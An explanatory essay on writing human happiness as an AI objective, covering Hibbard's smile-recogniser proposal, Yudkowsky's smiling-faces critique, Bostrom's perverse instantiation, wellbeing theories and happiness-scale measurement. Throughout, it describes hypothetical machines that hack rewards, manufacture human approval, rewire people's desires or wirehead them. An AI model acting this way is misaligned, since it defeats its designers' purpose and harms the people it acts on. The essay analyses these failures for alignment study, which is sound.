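# Specifying human happiness as an AI objective: what happens when an instruction or precaution is missing

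## Telling a machine to make people happy

Specifying human happiness as an objective for artificial intelligence means stating, in a form a machine can act on, what it is for people to be happy and what the machine may do to make them so. An objective is the outcome, described in words or as a quantity, that people build or tell a system to bring about. A chess program's objective is to win the game. Happiness is an obvious candidate for a machine that should benefit people in general, since nearly everyone wants it and people seldom need to explain the word to one another, but a machine does not start with that shared understanding. Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that most human values are implicit, meaning that people rely on them in their decisions without being aware of it and so cannot write them all down. A written objective will therefore tend to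 leave things out, and the results depend heavily on how a capable machine handles the omissions.

### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early proposal of this kind in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a magazine column on computer graphics. The column began with Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. The laws are a short example of a specification, the full statement of what a system should do, including its objective and its limits. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and that applying them requires judgement. A machine far more intelligent than its makers might look for loopholes in them, as a clever lawyer would.

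One way to remove the ambiguity would be an instruction-level specification, which spells out a rule for every case, as a programmer would, and leaves nothing to judgement. For "do not harm people", it would need separate entries for a surgeon's incision, an unwelcome diagnosis, a dangerous sport that somebody freely takes up, and so on. Hibbard thought this approach hopeless and compared it to expert systems, programs that run on hand-written rules and had not, in his view, produced intelligence.

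He proposed to give machines something like emotions instead. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recogniser permanently into more complex machines, where it would give positive rewards when people are happy and negative rewards when they are not. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to favour actions that have brought it reward. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as rewards, so that they would plan ahead.

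Value learning means inferring the objective from human behaviour, judgements or feedback instead of writing it down. Training the recogniser is a simple case, in which people indicate which expressions are happy and the machine learns the category. A proxy is a simpler or measurable stand-in for what people want. Smiles, cheerful voices and relaxed postures are usually good proxies for happiness, though a person can smile while miserable.

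Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he advised against reducing its values to a single number and took a mother's love for each of her children as the model. A machine that valued human company might impose itself on people who wanted to be alone, so he suggested rewarding it when people wanted its company. Each remedy addresses a particular bad outcome that Hibbard had foreseen.

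### The smiling faces

In a book chapter he circulated in draft in 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the column as an example of failure. He asked whether the recogniser might put a tiny picture of a smiling face in the same category as a smiling person. If it did, a powerful enough machine could earn far more reward by filling the galaxy with molecule-sized smiling faces than by looking after people.

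The argument depends on how machines learn categories. Any set of labelled examples fits many different categories, which classify those examples identically but differ on new ones. Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* illustrates how many there can be, using black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. No collection of photographs could narrow the choice to one. The category a machine learns therefore also depends on how its learning method generalises, and nothing guarantees that it generalises as its trainers would.

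Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a story he warned might be apocryphal. The US Army trains a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then sorts another 100 photographs without a mistake, but in the Pentagon's tests it does no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the forest photographs on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

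Hibbard's machine would have a further problem as its abilities grew. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing the people around it, so it behaves well and its trainers find nothing to correct. Later the optimisation pressure increases, meaning that the system searches more thoroughly for outcomes that score highly on its objective. It might tell jokes under light pressure, but under heavy pressure it also considers outcomes unlike any training example, and by then it may be too powerful for its trainers to correct.

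### Hibbard's replies and the two-layer design

Within days of reading the draft, Hibbard replied in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), an email to several public mailing lists, that he had never proposed networks like the army's. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which molecular pictures would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a summary for the web, he called Yudkowsky's scenario contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a face.

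Yudkowsky thought the machine could easily tell the two apart, but that sorting them as people would wish requires information that is in neither of them. The machine would not necessarily treat its own sorting as an error, either. Yudkowsky's first reply (2006) stressed that nobody hands an AI its code to inspect and return if it seems wrong, since the AI consists of that code. A separate dispute is whether a machine clever enough to see what its makers meant would act on it. Loosemore argues Hibbard's side in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*.

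The exchange made some progress. In his third message (2006), Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize as accurately as any human", and gave a reason to expect success. People agree very widely about what is and isn't a human being, and a machine whose rewards depend on matching that agreement should learn to match it. This is a fair answer to the molecular smiling face, about which nobody disagrees. It is less convincing for cases that nobody has yet considered. *Magical Categories* gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support became the subject of a moral dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching it off was murder, because the people labelling them would not have had to consider that question. A machine that remakes the world would continually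 produce new cases of this sort.

Hibbard had already changed the design by the time of the exchange. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) replaced the fixed recogniser with two sets of learning processes that run side by side. One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognises. The other learns how to act in the world, and its reward is human happiness as the first set currently defines it. This lets the recogniser keep up with a changing world. As safeguards, Hibbard added that the machine should give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that it does not pursue immediate pleasure that leads to later misery, and should weigh unhappiness more than happiness. It might also keep counting people after their deaths at the most unhappy value, which removes the incentive to kill the unhappy.

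Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs. A machine also observes human agreement, so it can manufacture that too. In *Magical Categories* the machine mass-produces things that resemble programmers and affirm that hydrogen atoms are happiness. The image is as extravagant as the smiling faces, but it identifies a real weakness in the design, which replaces one proxy, the smile, with another, approval. The design is also partly circular. The recogniser is trained on the agreement of those it already counts as people, so an early error about who counts could prevent its own correction.

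Yet the 2004 design does fix one problem. Unlike a fixed recogniser, one that keeps asking people can learn from a mistake that its trainers discover late, as long as the machine has not manipulated the people who answer. Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he would intervene if anyone set out to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. In a later note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he describes the column's technical solution as an informal part of a mainly political argument. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he proposes a much more elaborate design, with separate provisions to address unintended side effects of the machine's plans, corruption of the source of its rewards, and a known objection to averaging people's welfare. He concludes that simple designs will not work and that a complex one, including his own, is likely to contain errors.

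### "Make us smile" and "make us happy"

Much of this exchange concerned what a machine would learn from examples. Suppose the machine learns perfectly, so that its category of smiles contains every expression Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. *Magical Categories* argues that the result would still be a disaster, because a powerful machine could fix human faces in a permanent smile and make copies of them. Those smiles would be real, so the machine would have met its objective without misclassifying anything.

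In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants a machine to value possible worlds in proportion to the happiness they contain. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. A philosopher's paraphrase does not help, because the language lacks those words too. The definition must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of computer memory. Other goals have the same problem. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks what would count as a paperclip if the objective were to make as many as possible. Do staples count, or clips too small to hold any paper, or clips in a world where no paper and no people remain? Showing the machine a sample clip and asking for more things like it leaves open what "like it" means.

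Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for an outcome that satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. An account of his book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes his two best-known cases. A superintelligence told to "make us smile" might paralyse human facial muscles into permanent smiles, because this takes less effort than being funny. If the programmers then prohibited direct interference with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them instead. A superintelligence told to "make us happy" might implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leave them on.

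The wordings fail in different ways. "Make us smile" specifies an outward sign, whatever its cause, so it allows smiles without happiness. The added clause rules out one cause but still allows similar ones, because it mentions the muscles and not the reason for objecting to the paralysis. "Make us happy" specifies the inner state, or one interpretation of it, but allows pleasure unconnected to anything in a person's life, and surgery on people who have refused it. These instructions can leave out values or precautions. An omitted value is something people care about that the objective does not mention, such as friendship or knowing the truth about one's situation. A missing precaution is an unstated limit on how a system may pursue its goal, such as the need for consent before an operation.

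These thought experiments involve machines of almost unlimited power, and the IEET account admits it is hard to say how seriously to take such far-fetched outcomes. Less dramatic versions are familiar and can arise without superintelligence when there is a reason to pursue a proxy for the real goal. Heylighen cites reward hacking, in which a reinforcement learning system collects its reward through a loophole without doing what its designers wanted. He connects it with Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, universities that judge scientists by their number of publications can expect more papers of lower quality.

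An obvious response to each failure is to name something closer to what people want. In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky sketches a series of such changes, from smiling faces to pleasure, then happiness, then "true happiness", and finally an instruction to do what the speaker means. Each change makes it harder to claim that people can "just" write the goal down. The last instruction leaves the machine to work out all of the goal's content.

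### Three kinds of fault

A machine meant to make people happy can go wrong in three ways, and Hibbard and Yudkowsky were often arguing about different ones.

Designers may specify the wrong goal, or only part of the right one. The machine then learns exactly what they asked for and pursues it competently, as in Bostrom's example of faces paralysed into smiles.

The machine may instead have learned something other than the specification. In the tank story, the army reasonably wanted a tank detector, but training produced a detector of cloudy days.

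A machine may also have a sound objective, learn it correctly, and still carry it out badly. For example, it might persuade a lonely man to move to a livelier town because it wrongly predicts that he would be happier there.

Poor execution and a wrong specification need different remedies. Greater intelligence should help with poor execution, since a better model of the lonely man yields better predictions. It does not by itself correct a wrong specification, and it may make the results worse, because a more capable machine finds more of the outcomes that the wording failed to exclude. In his charge of contradiction, Hibbard treats the smiling faces as a failure of intelligence, but Yudkowsky meant them as an example of intelligence serving the wrong goal. In the chapter later reprinted as *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Yudkowsky distinguishes philosophical failure, which is choosing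 the wrong target, from technical failure, which is mistakenly believing that a system will work in untested conditions. The philosopher Colin Allen, who commented on the reprint, found the distinction sound but about as useful in practice as advice to buy low and sell high.

Mistakes in specifying an objective are not always distinct from mistakes in learning it. When designers convey their objective only through examples, as Hibbard planned to, they have no separate text to check the machine's learning against. One can say either that the machine learned the wrong category or that the examples never specified the right one. When designers do state an objective, the two kinds of mistake are easier to separate. The distinction matters for deciding what to repair, because even perfect training and execution would still deliver whatever the statement specified.

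When people write out human happiness as a goal, they can specify it wrongly or incompletely. This raises two questions that are easily confused. One is whether more careful wording, learning from people, or both can close the gaps in the specification. The other is how much harm a gap does if it stays open.

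## What the word happiness leaves undecided

Anyone who specifies happiness as an objective must first decide what the word means. It can describe an hour's mood or a whole life. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* lists four philosophical accounts of happiness: tranquillity, a high balance of pleasure over pain, satisfaction with one's life, and a stable emotional condition. Wellbeing is the broader idea of how well a life goes for the person living it. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that philosophers generally divide theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonism identifies wellbeing with pleasure, desire theories with getting what one wants, and objective list theories with several goods such as knowledge and friendship. Many social scientists prefer a fourth candidate, satisfaction with life.

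Ordinary usage does not settle the choice. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted*, a blog post, describes a survey by the philosopher Dan Haybron about a man who believes his life is going well when everything in it is going catastrophically badly. Participants called him happy but denied that he had wellbeing. But *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) reports a later series of studies, which found that "happy", "doing well" and "good life" all depended far more on a person's state of mind than on outward conditions.

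One way to test a definition of happiness is to write it as an instruction and look for the easiest way to satisfy it, as Bostrom did with "make us smile." If most people would reject the result, either the definition leaves out something they care about or they are wrong to reject it.

### Pleasure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines hedonism as the view that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of a pleasure depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. Written as an instruction, hedonism becomes "Produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain in human lives."

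Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, consider what an extremely powerful machine might do with such an instruction. On the account of the brain they cite, pleasure is a gloss that certain brain regions add to sensations, not a sensation itself. The machine could therefore add the maximum gloss to everything a person feels, with much the same result as Bostrom's electrodes. It could also restructure people's brains so that they get this gloss from one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground. If the instruction covered all minds, the machine might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating a single blissful moment. If the instruction were only to minimize suffering, the machine could satisfy it even more simply by killing everyone painlessly.

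Most people would presumably refuse to spend their lives lying on the ground in bliss. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) makes a more attractive offer to test whether anything besides experience matters to people. He imagines a device that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person wants, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while the person floats in a tank and believes it is all really happening. Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug in for life. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and somebody in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

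The argument against hedonism can take two forms, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* distinguishes. In the deductive form, most reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, so reality is good for people in itself, so hedonism is false. This does not follow, because people can value something that is not in fact good for them. The more convincing form is an inference to the best explanation:

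1. Most people would refuse the machine even though it offers them more pleasure.
2. The best explanation is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
3. Hedonism allows nothing but pleasure to be good for people in itself, so it is probably false.

Both premises depend on how people actually answer and why, which philosophers have since investigated with surveys.

### What the surveys found

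In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's scenario to first-year philosophy and marketing students. Of the 79 who answered, 66 (about 84%) preferred reality, which supports the first premise. The second is more doubtful, because about a third of those who refused seemed to reject the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned duties to their families, which are a reason to refuse the machine but not evidence about what is good for the person choosing.

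They may also have been showing status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to remain as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the question. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, he asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole lives so far had taken place inside a machine, and that they could now leave. He varied what he told them about the life outside:

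- Given no details, 54% chose reality.
- Told that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, 13% did.
- Told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did.

If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality so highly, far more of them should have wanted to leave De Brigard's. In another version, he told participants that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% stayed in the machine. However, each condition had only about 24 students. The Monaco result is also hard to reconcile with hedonism, since half the participants declined what was presumably a very pleasant life.

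Reversing the question does not remove the bias, because it makes the machine the familiar option. Weijers therefore wrote a scenario about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and participants decide which would be best for him, ignoring effects on anyone else. About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's version.

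Status quo bias accounts for only part of that difference. Weijers had also tested intermediate versions, and *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) breaks the gap of roughly 40 percentage points into steps. Removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 points, and deciding for a stranger instead of oneself for another 12. Splitting the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality, the step aimed directly at the status quo, added the last 12.

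Boris's case is also hard to use in defence of hedonism because his life in the machine would be much more enjoyable than his real one. Someone who thinks that reality matters, but that pleasure matters more, could still conclude that he should choose the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Cosker-Rowland (2017) rewrote the case so that both lives would be equally happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose reality. The survey offered no option for "it makes no difference", which is the hedonist's answer, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious flaw. However, participants had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 indicated that the two lives were equally good. A better objection is that choosing reality in this version involves no loss of happiness, so even a fairly confident hedonist should choose it in case hedonism is false.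 The result suggests that people give reality some weight, but does not show how much.

More recent surveys give less clear results. When Weijers offered a cleaned-up version of Nozick's machine to 140 Americans online, 42% thought they should accept. Among another 101, who read that their families and friends had all entered machines of their own, 68% thought so. He concludes that relationships matter to people more than reality does. This fits an earlier suggestion by the philosopher Basil Smith that people who refuse the machine may be rationally attached to particular people and places, not biased. But a hedonist can point out that a world without one's family would also be less pleasant, so the comparison does not show whether people value relationships for themselves or for the pleasure they bring.

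On this evidence, Nozick's scenario no longer looks like a decisive refutation of hedonism. But the surveys do not show that the machine's easiest solution is acceptable. Researchers offered participants a varied imaginary life that feels full of choices and relationships, and most did not ask about bliss alone. Hindriks and Douven came closest when they replaced the experience machine with a pill and found that the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. But the pill changes how people feel while leaving them living in the real world, which is still very different from lying on the ground.

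### Satisfaction with life

On a life satisfaction account, people's lives go well to the extent that they judge their lives as a whole to be going well. Researchers usually ask people to give that judgement as a score. The corresponding instruction to an AI is "Make people judge their lives as favourably as possible."

The easiest response is to change how people judge their lives without improving those lives. A machine could drug people into approving of whatever they have, persuade them to expect very little, or deceive them. In a later discussion, from 1989, Nozick describes a man who is proud of his art, his marriage and his children. His critics and friends secretly laugh at his work, his wife is unfaithful, and his children detest him. He will never find out, so he would rate his life highly, yet few people would want such a life for their own children.

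Deprivation can have a similar effect without anybody intending it. People who cannot get something often stop wanting it, and philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive preferences. Suppose a woman grew up where girls did not go to school and now sincerely says that her life could hardly be better. A machine that judges her happiness by her answer will have no reason to improve her life, and it might even treat keeping other girls out of school as an easy way to produce contented adults.

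Not every adjustment of this kind is a loss. A man who can no longer walk after an accident may be deeply dissatisfied for a year and then come to value his life as much as before. Many people would say that his life really is going well again, and would find it insulting to him if a machine discounted his opinion. The satisfaction score is high in both cases, so to treat them differently, the machine would need a separate standard for telling good adaptation from bad.

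Replacing satisfaction with desire would not obviously help. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* argues that life satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from one type of desire theory, which counts only desires about one's life as a whole.

### Satisfied desires

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes desire theories as the view that wellbeing is "a matter of getting what you want". On the standard version, what a person wants must actually happen, and feeling satisfied is neither necessary nor enough. This handles Nozick's experience machine fairly well, because someone who wants to write a novel does not get what they want by hallucinating one. Oddly, it also implies that the minority who do want to plug in would be better off inside.

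Desire theories also owe much of their popularity to economics. Pleasure is hard to measure, whereas economists can observe what people choose and infer what they prefer. But choices are an imperfect guide to wellbeing. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) gives the example of somebody who browses social media all day because they prefer to, yet is no better off, even in the short term.

As an instruction, the theory becomes "Fulfil people's desires as completely as possible." Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a powerful machine could do this more easily by changing the desires than by changing the world. One person's desires are often inconsistent, and different people's desires conflict, so no world could satisfy all of them as they stand. But the machine could satisfy everyone at once by rewiring them to want only to lie quietly on the ground. Their desires would be real and really fulfilled,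 so requiring real fulfilment does not rule this out.

One precaution is to count only the desires people have now, or would have had without the machine's interference, though this would still include the desires of the woman who never went to school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. Offered work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, he stays because he has no idea what those lives would be like. He might well have been happier as a gardener. A machine forbidden to influence his desires could not show him a garden, because that might change what he wants. If some influence is allowed, someone has to explain how showing him a garden differs from rewiring his brain, since the instruction to "fulfil his desires" does not distinguish between them.

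Philosophers have refined the theory to handle some of these cases. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose each morning. Adding up satisfied desires makes addiction look beneficial, which is a reason to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole. The monk has such a desire, but it rests on ignorance, so other versions of the theory count what people would want if they were fully informed. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A machine that applied only this definition would help her count. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, while others take the example as proof that information is not enough.

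### A list of goods

Objective list theories hold that certain things make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. In *The Desirability of the Good*, Reichlin (2025) defends a list of six: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy, and health. The instruction would be "Give people as much of these six goods as possible."

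A list names more of what people care about, so it excludes many of the outcomes described so far. Somebody lying blissfully on the ground, for example, has no friends and achieves nothing. But the easiest way for a machine to satisfy the list is to supply the least demanding thing that counts as each item. It could assign everyone a companion, have them memorise telephone directories, and set them easy puzzles. Most people would say that this misses the point of friendship, knowledge and achievement, but explaining why requires a fuller definition of each. Reichlin accepts stamp collecting as an achievement but not counting blades of grass, because a goal must have a recognisable place in human life. This is a sensible judgement for a person to make, but it would be difficult to turn into a rule.

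Someone also has to write the list. The psychologist Martin Seligman proposes positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. His list does not include health, knowledge or autonomy, while Reichlin doubts that pleasure as such belongs on a list at all. Religion, play and virtue are also in dispute. To avoid an arbitrary choice, Reichlin sets out five conditions that a genuine good must meet:

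- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most people who have it welcome it, even if they did not want it before.
- The satisfaction it gives lasts.
- People can come to appreciate its benefit even if they had not noticed it.
- People miss it deeply when they lose it.

These conditions give some protection against a machine that changes people's wants. Reichlin treats desires as evidence that something is good, not as what makes it good, so friendship would remain valuable even if the machine made everybody indifferent to it. This also helps with adaptation, since the woman who never went to school might appreciate education once she had some. But the machine may now overrule people about their own lives, which is why critics call such theories elitist. One compromise is to count a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it, although this gives the machine a reason to adjust people's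 tastes again.

The machine must also weigh the items against one another. Suppose a job abroad would bring a woman great professional success but separate her from her friends. A machine that adds up the goods needs a rate of exchange between achievement and friendship, and if the rate is wrong, it may sacrifice nearly all of one for a little more of the other. Reichlin deliberately provides no fixed ranking, because people can reasonably give the goods different priorities. This is attractive in a theory of wellbeing but leaves a gap in an instruction. The machine's designers could fill the gap by letting the woman decide, but they would then be relying on her judgement instead of a written rule, and would have to specify what the machine may do to influence it.

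### Is there a short definition at all?

Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from failures like these that human values are complex and difficult to specify. They start with a thought experiment about a Golem Genie, named after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. The genie will enforce any moral principles it is given, literally and throughout the universe. They argue that none of the moral theories they examine would produce a universe people want, but admit that they cannot show this for every theory. They then turn to psychology and neuroscience for stronger evidence.

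Evidence from psychology suggests that people do not know their own values well. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and the rest readily explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. Some said they liked the woman's smile, although the woman they had originally picked looked solemn. Moral judgements also seem to shift with things people would consider irrelevant, such as the smell of fresh bread or whether they feel clean.

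Evidence from neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, suggests that people assign value through at least two processes. One leads them to repeat whatever has been rewarding before, and the other lets them pursue goals by predicting the results of their actions. Both change with experience. The value people assign to a thing can also depend on a shifting point of comparison, such as whether they already feel that they own it.

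This is good evidence that asking people what they value, or copying down what their brains do, will not readily produce a specification, but much weaker evidence that no short definition exists. People may fail to describe their own values because the values are complicated, or because they have poor access to something simple. A complicated mechanism can also compute something simple. A pocket calculator has intricate circuits, but the rules of addition are short. How people choose is also a separate question from what is good for them, so a hedonist could accept all these findings and still hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain.

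Muehlhauser and Helm allow that a simpler specification may be possible. They suggest that the goal-directed process might contain a fairly consistent set of values, which the other process obscures. They also recommend looking at what people would value if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have, and say that these values "might be simpler and easier to specify". This recommendation fits in a sentence, but using it would mean deciding whose values to extrapolate, by what method, and what to do if the results disagree, so the procedure would need much of the detail that the sentence omits. Their argument therefore supports the claim that nobody has found an adequate short definition, but leaves open whether one exists and whether there is a single fact for it to capture.

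### The hedonist's defence

All these tests assume that when most people reject an outcome, the definition that led to it is flawed. A hedonist can reply that people's judgement is at fault instead. Muehlhauser and Helm's own evidence supports this reply. They reject pleasure as the only value partly because people dislike the imagined results, but then present research suggesting that irrelevant influences affect people's judgements and that people often invent the reasons they give. De Brigard (2025) suggests in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that people may also refuse Nozick's machine because they are averse to risk. Philosophers cannot easily claim to be more reliable. Among the people in Guido Löhr's study who preferred reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had misread or resisted the terms of the story.

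Hedonists can even explain why people would reject hedonism if it were true. People who constantly aim at pleasure tend to get less of it, because they cannot become absorbed in a book or a game. People who think reading and friendship matter for their own sake will probably enjoy life more. So a hedonist should expect most people to believe that pleasure is not everything, and may be glad that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this the strongest reply available to hedonists, and criticises the habit of dismissing hedonism after briefly mentioning the experience machine.

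The reply shows that people might reject hedonism even if it were true, but it doesn't show that hedonism is true. A defender of desire theory could equally dismiss horror at the rewired people on the ground as a prejudice, since those people have everything they want. To prefer one defence to the other, we need an independent reason to believe the definition it defends. Hedonists' reason is that nothing could benefit people unless they enjoyed it, but this is an intuition too, and it could be as mistaken as the intuitions it is meant to overrule. Nozick makes the related point that people who decide every case by applying their theory can never discover that the theory is wrong.

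Even if hedonism is the correct theory of wellbeing, a hedonist may have reason not to instruct a machine to maximise pleasure. A theory of what is good for people does not settle what anyone may do to them, so a hedonist can consistently forbid the machine to operate on someone who refuses. The instruction alone lacks that precaution. It also gives people little chance to change their minds, because those whose brains the machine had altered to find bliss in lying still would be unlikely to ask for the alteration to be undone.

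## Measuring happiness and adding it up across people

Even with a settled definition, a machine could not observe happiness directly. It would have to work from data, such as survey answers or brain scans, and it would need a rule for combining different people's data into one quantity to increase. Each step involves choices that the definition leaves open.

### What the machine would have as data

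Most economic research on happiness relies on surveys that ask people to judge their lives as a whole. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) reviews these surveys and the alternatives. The US General Social Survey asks whether people are "very happy, pretty happy, or not too happy", and the World Values Survey asks for a satisfaction score from 1 to 10. Such surveys cost little to run, and the answers are consistent with other evidence. People who report being happy smile more in company, seem happy to their friends and spouses, and are less likely to kill themselves. But the answers depend on the wording and order of the questions and on the respondent's mood.

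Experience sampling comes closer to what a hedonist wants to know. Participants carry a device that prompts them at random moments to report how they feel right then, and researchers add up the reports. The total leaves out people's judgement of their lives as a whole. The method also costs more than a survey, and as of 2008 nobody had used it on a large scale, although a machine in constant contact with people could probably do it cheaply.

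In the day reconstruction method, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each one. The researcher then decides how much each episode adds to the total, so an exhausting afternoon with a sick child may count only as a bad afternoon, whatever the parent thinks of it.

Both methods still require someone to judge how much better one feeling is than another. The U-index avoids this by measuring only the share of the day in which a person's strongest feeling is unpleasant. But it ignores all differences between pleasant states. Someone who is mildly content all day gets the same score as someone who is overjoyed or sedated.

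Brain scans also depend on self-reports, though they might seem more objective. Happy people tend to show more activity in the left prefrontal cortex than in the right, but researchers discovered this by comparing brain activity with what people said about their own happiness, so scans can't measure happiness more accurately than those reports do.

### Bond and Lang's objection

Suppose the designers choose a satisfaction survey with three possible answers, numbered 1 to 3. The answers are ordered, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that such answers therefore almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average.

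A simplified example shows the difficulty. Everyone in group A answers 2, while group B is divided between the extremes.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean | Mean if 3 becomes 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Group B | 60% | 0% | 40% | 1.8 | 2.6 |

With the usual labels, group A is happier on average. Relabelling the top answer as 5 keeps the answers in the same order and changes nobody's response, but it puts group B ahead. The two groups tie when the top label is 3.5, where the gap between the top two labels is one and a half times the gap between the bottom two.

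More sophisticated statistics do not remove the problem. Researchers often treat each answer as a range on a hidden, continuous scale and assume that happiness follows a bell curve. In a working paper, Bond and Lang (2014) imagine two groups. In the first, 20% are very happy, 25% pretty happy and 55% not too happy. In the second, the shares are 15%, 30% and 55%. The first group looks happier however one numbers the answers. Yet if the two boundaries between answers lie at 0 and 1 for everyone, the best-fitting bell curves give the first group the lower average, −0.18 against −0.14. The first group has more people at the top and fewer in the middle, so its curve must be wider. Because 55% of each group falls below the bottom boundary, both averages do too, and the wider curve's average is further below.

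Bond and Lang then prove that if two groups' distributions have the same basic shape but different spreads, their cumulative curves, which show the share of people below each level of happiness, must cross. Stretching the scale far enough on one side of the crossing reverses the order of the averages without changing anyone's answer. Only exactly equal spreads would prevent this, and they almost never occur in real data. The proof also assumes that happiness has no upper or lower limit. Without that assumption, some pairs of curves do not cross, though many still do.

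The reversals affect real findings. Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment, offered families in poor neighbourhoods housing vouchers usable only in areas with little poverty. If happiness is assumed to follow a bell curve, the families offered these vouchers averaged 0.60 and the control group 0.44. But happiness varied more in the control group, and a moderately skewed scale is enough to erase the difference. National rankings also depend on the direction of the skew. Ghana ranges from the happiest country in the sample to the third least happy, while Great Britain stays between second and eighth.

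Other reversals need much stranger scales. General Social Survey answers suggest that American women became less happy relative to men after the early 1970s. Bond and Lang reverse this trend with a scale on which all happy people are within 0.02 points of one another and 5% of people are below −250. They admit that this is fairly skewed, but point out that it fits the answers as well as a bell curve does. The dispute therefore depends on whether other evidence can rule it out.

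### Replies, and how people use the scales

One reply is to compare medians instead of means, as *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) proposes. The median person has as many people above as below, and stretching the scale cannot change who that person is. In the simplified example, the median answer is 2 in group A and 1 in group B, so group A stays ahead under any labels that keep the answers in order. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) adds that economists had often already estimated medians but described them as means, so they could keep their results and change the description.

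Comparing medians works less well when both fall within the same answer, as they usually do in American data, where the typical person is "pretty happy". Researchers then need to know where people are within that range. Liu and Netzer suggest using response times, because people tend to answer faster when they are far from the boundary between two answers. The median is also a poor objective for a machine, since just under half the population could become miserable without changing it.

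Another reply is to ask people what the numbers mean to them. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised June 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to arrange the answers from 0 to 10 along a line, with gaps that matched how they had used the scale. Each arrangement was scored from 0, for equal gaps, to 1, where a single gap takes up the whole line. Averages were around 0.15 to 0.20, and very few people scored above 0.5. By the same formula, relabelling 3 as 5 in the simplified example scores 0.5, and hardly anyone uses the scale unevenly enough to justify that. But a relabelling that scores just above 0.2 already puts group B ahead of group A, so group A's lead is still fragile.

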